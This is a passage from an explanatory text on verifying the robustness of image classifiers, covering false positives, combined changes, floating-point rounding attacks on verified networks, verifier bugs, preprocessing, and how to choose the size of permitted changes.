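A badly chosen set can also produce failures that aren't errors. A sloppy 0 with a tail may look like a 6, and a classifier may answer 6 after a slight change. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks with 1,000 images and per-pixel limits of 0.03 and 0.05. They used nine other networks in place of a human expert and counted a label as acceptable if at least three of the nine chose it.

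The paper reports that 6.9% of the MNIST counterexamples had an acceptable label. That matches the count for one network at one limit, 48 out of 695. The paper's counts for all three networks and both limits add up to 190 out of 3,320, or 5.7%. In a manual check of the 695 counterexamples, 13 of the 48 that the nine networks had accepted were real errors, and 44 of the other 647 were not. The excusable counterexamples therefore number 35 plus 44, or 79, which is 11.4% of the 695, although the paper gives 12.86%.

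Nearly nine in ten counterexamples were therefore still mistakes by this more generous standard. When Afzal and colleagues also changed the property to allow any label that the nine networks accept for the reference image, the number of images with a proof in the same test rose only from 294 to 307. Ambiguous digits explain some failures, but this network would still have failed on about two-thirds of the images.

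### Two changes at once

Classifier B shows how two separate proofs can fail to cover both changes together. It labels the simplified 7 correctly after an upward shift of 0.014, which adds 684 × 0.014 = 9.58 to the total of 100. It also copes with a one-pixel white dot, which adds 1. Both increases are less than the 10 that B can absorb. If someone brightens the digit and then adds the dot, the shift affects 683 background pixels and the dot replaces the other one:

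100 + 683 × 0.014 + 1 = 110.56

B now returns 8, although both proofs were correct.

To rule out errors when the brightness changes and a mark is added, the property has to allow both changes at once. For a one-pixel white dot, a tester can put the dot in each of the 784 positions and run a brightness proof for each. The property also has to specify the order of the changes. A drop of white paint on a page darkens along with the page, so the tester should add it before changing the brightness. A faulty camera pixel can stay white in any light, so the tester should add it afterward.

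Elboher and colleagues checked noise and brightness together on their runway classifier, using five noise limits from 0 to 0.2 and six brightness limits from 0 to 0.5, which makes 30 combinations for each image. The verifier can skip many of these by following the boundary between proofs and failures, because a proof also holds for any smaller limits and a failure also holds for any larger ones. With *m* limits for each change, the number of checks grows in proportion to *m* instead of *m*², as long as none times out.

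### Rounding errors

A property proved with exact arithmetic can fail on a real computer, which rounds nearly every result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. If a classifier changes its label at 100.5, two programs with identical weights can return different labels for the same image because they add in different orders.

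Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to find counterexamples to properties that a complete verifier had reported as proved. The verifier was MIPVerify, which Tjeng and colleagues built. Jia and Rinard started with 32 MNIST digits on which it had proved a network robust to per-pixel changes of up to 0.1, and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs with a smaller limit. They proceeded in three steps:

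1. They dimmed an image by multiplying every pixel by the same factor, and searched for the point where the verdict switched from "proved" to "not robust". They kept an image just on the proved side.
2. They used the verifier to find the altered version of the dimmed image on which the correct label had the smallest lead.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until the program that runs the network returned a wrong label.

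The attack was tested on five standard ways of computing the same network. It found an image inside the permitted set that gets the wrong label despite a reported proof in 16 of 160 cases for MNIST and 66 of 160 for CIFAR-10. The most vulnerable method was a fast one that rounds less accurately, which accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

These figures come from reference images that Jia and Rinard deliberately chose because the lead was almost zero, so we can't conclude that a quarter of all proofs are wrong. A rounding error is much less likely to matter for an ordinary digit with a larger lead. But an attacker who controls the input can also choose an image with almost no lead. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness on 29 of the 32 original digits and on none of the dimmed ones. Its looser limits happened to leave enough margin to absorb the rounding error.

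That protection disappears if the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one neuron is exactly at the point where it would switch on. CROWN proved that the neuron always stays off, but rounding switched it on in all five programs. This matters to anyone who accepts a supplier's network because of a robustness proof.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving the property for a limit of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the verifier's errors are smaller than the gap. A sounder method rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always lies between them. The proof then holds only for programs whose rounding it allows for, and switching to a faster method of calculation or to less precise numbers can invalidate it. Another option is to restrict the network to numbers that the computer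 can add and multiply exactly, but researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers can also contain programming mistakes. Jia and Rinard note that researchers had seen both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give wrong results on large sets of problems, and that MIPVerify had sometimes returned "not a number" for networks with some of their connections removed.

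A wrong verdict of "proved" is hard to notice because, unlike a counterexample, it usually comes with nothing a user can easily check. Running a second verifier can expose the error if the two disagree, but on the hardest problems only one may finish.

Test problems with known counterexamples can expose a faulty verifier. A benchmark's designers can build a network with a planted counterexample that attacks rarely find. Any verifier that claims to have proved that the property holds for that network must be wrong. Jia and Rinard's image pairs can serve the same purpose if the test specifies which program runs the network. A verifier that passes such tests may still have errors elsewhere.

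### What happens before the image reaches the network

The proof applies to the numbers that enter the network, which other programs usually produce. Suppose a digit reader scales and centres every scan as MNIST's creators did, and a drip lands above and to the left of a 7, where the corner of the finished image would be. The ink now spans about 24 pixels instead of 20, so the program shrinks the 7 by about a sixth. It then shifts the 7 down and to the right to keep the ink's centre of mass in the middle. The proof covers only images that add a dot to the original, so it does not cover this smaller, shifted 7.

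The runway classifier has a similar first stage. A program cuts out a 224 by 224 pixel area around an object and reduces it to 32 by 32, so each pixel the network receives represents a 7 by 7 block. If the program averages each block, a single white pixel on a black background becomes a grey value of about 0.02. If it keeps one pixel from each block, the white pixel either vanishes or turns the whole block white. A proof about the small image doesn't show which of these happens. It also assumes that the object has already been found and centred correctly.

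Real light seldom changes every pixel by the same amount. Classifier A is robust on the image (0.6, 0.5) for all uniform shifts of up to 0.1, but a shadow that removes a fifth of the first pixel's value alone gives (0.48, 0.5), which A labels 1. A property that allows each pixel to change independently by up to 0.12 would cover this shadow, and A would fail it.

Cameras also don't store pixel values in direct proportion to the light they receive. In a common encoding, the stored value is roughly the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2. Halving the light then multiplies every stored value by about 0.73, so a pixel at 0.8 falls by 0.22 and one at 0.2 falls by 0.05. Automatic exposure may cancel part of the change, or brighten a whole scene because one corner is dark. A tester who knows the camera can add a layer that applies its formula, as with brightness and contrast, but the proof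 then describes the real camera only as accurately as the formula does.

### Choosing the size limit

Researchers often take a size limit from earlier work so that they can compare results, as Afzal and colleagues did with the values from the VNN-COMP competition. This is reasonable for comparing verifiers, but it gives no reason to think the limit suits a particular digit reader. Bosman and colleagues point out that a tester may not know what size of change is acceptable, and they prefer to report the largest safe change for every image, though someone still has to decide whether those changes are large enough.

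Studies of human performance can set an upper limit on the permitted change, since a property shouldn't require a label that people would reject. In Jacobsen and colleagues' study, all the volunteers gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. A tester could use this as a baseline and increase the permitted change until agreement falls noticeably below it. This is easy for brightness because one number describes the whole set of permitted changes, and people can look at examples from the full range.

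When each pixel can change independently, people can check only a tiny sample of the possible images. That sample has to include images that someone has deliberately tried to turn into another digit. At a limit of 0.4, changes made by hand altered the digit far more often than automatic ones did, and a study that used only random noise would probably have found almost no altered digits. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits are easier to confuse than others, so a single limit may be too large for some images and needlessly small for the rest.

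A better distance measure can't remove the need for these judgments. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always puts images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits is as hard as classifying every image perfectly. With such a measure, a program could label any image by copying the label of the nearest labeled example.

A classifier has to cope with at least the changes it will meet in use, so operating conditions set a lower limit on the size of change to test. Airbus recorded video on 400 flights over two years, and engineers could use recordings like these to measure how much scene brightness varies. Elboher and colleagues instead tested a range of round values up to 0.5. They argue that engineers can partly control camera noise by knowing the camera well and filtering its images, while weather and time of day are much less predictable. On that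 view, a generous limit is more important for brightness than for noise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects verification to help show that a network meets its requirements, but notes that current methods can handle only a limited range of networks and properties.

The same approach works for marks. If the digits on a form are 5 millimetres tall and fill the 20-pixel box, a dot 3 pixels wide is 0.75 millimetres across. A bank could measure the stray marks on a few thousand real forms and choose a size that covers nearly all of them. If a mark is so large that the bank's clerks can't read the digit, the bank shouldn't expect a classifier to read it either, and should return the form to the customer.
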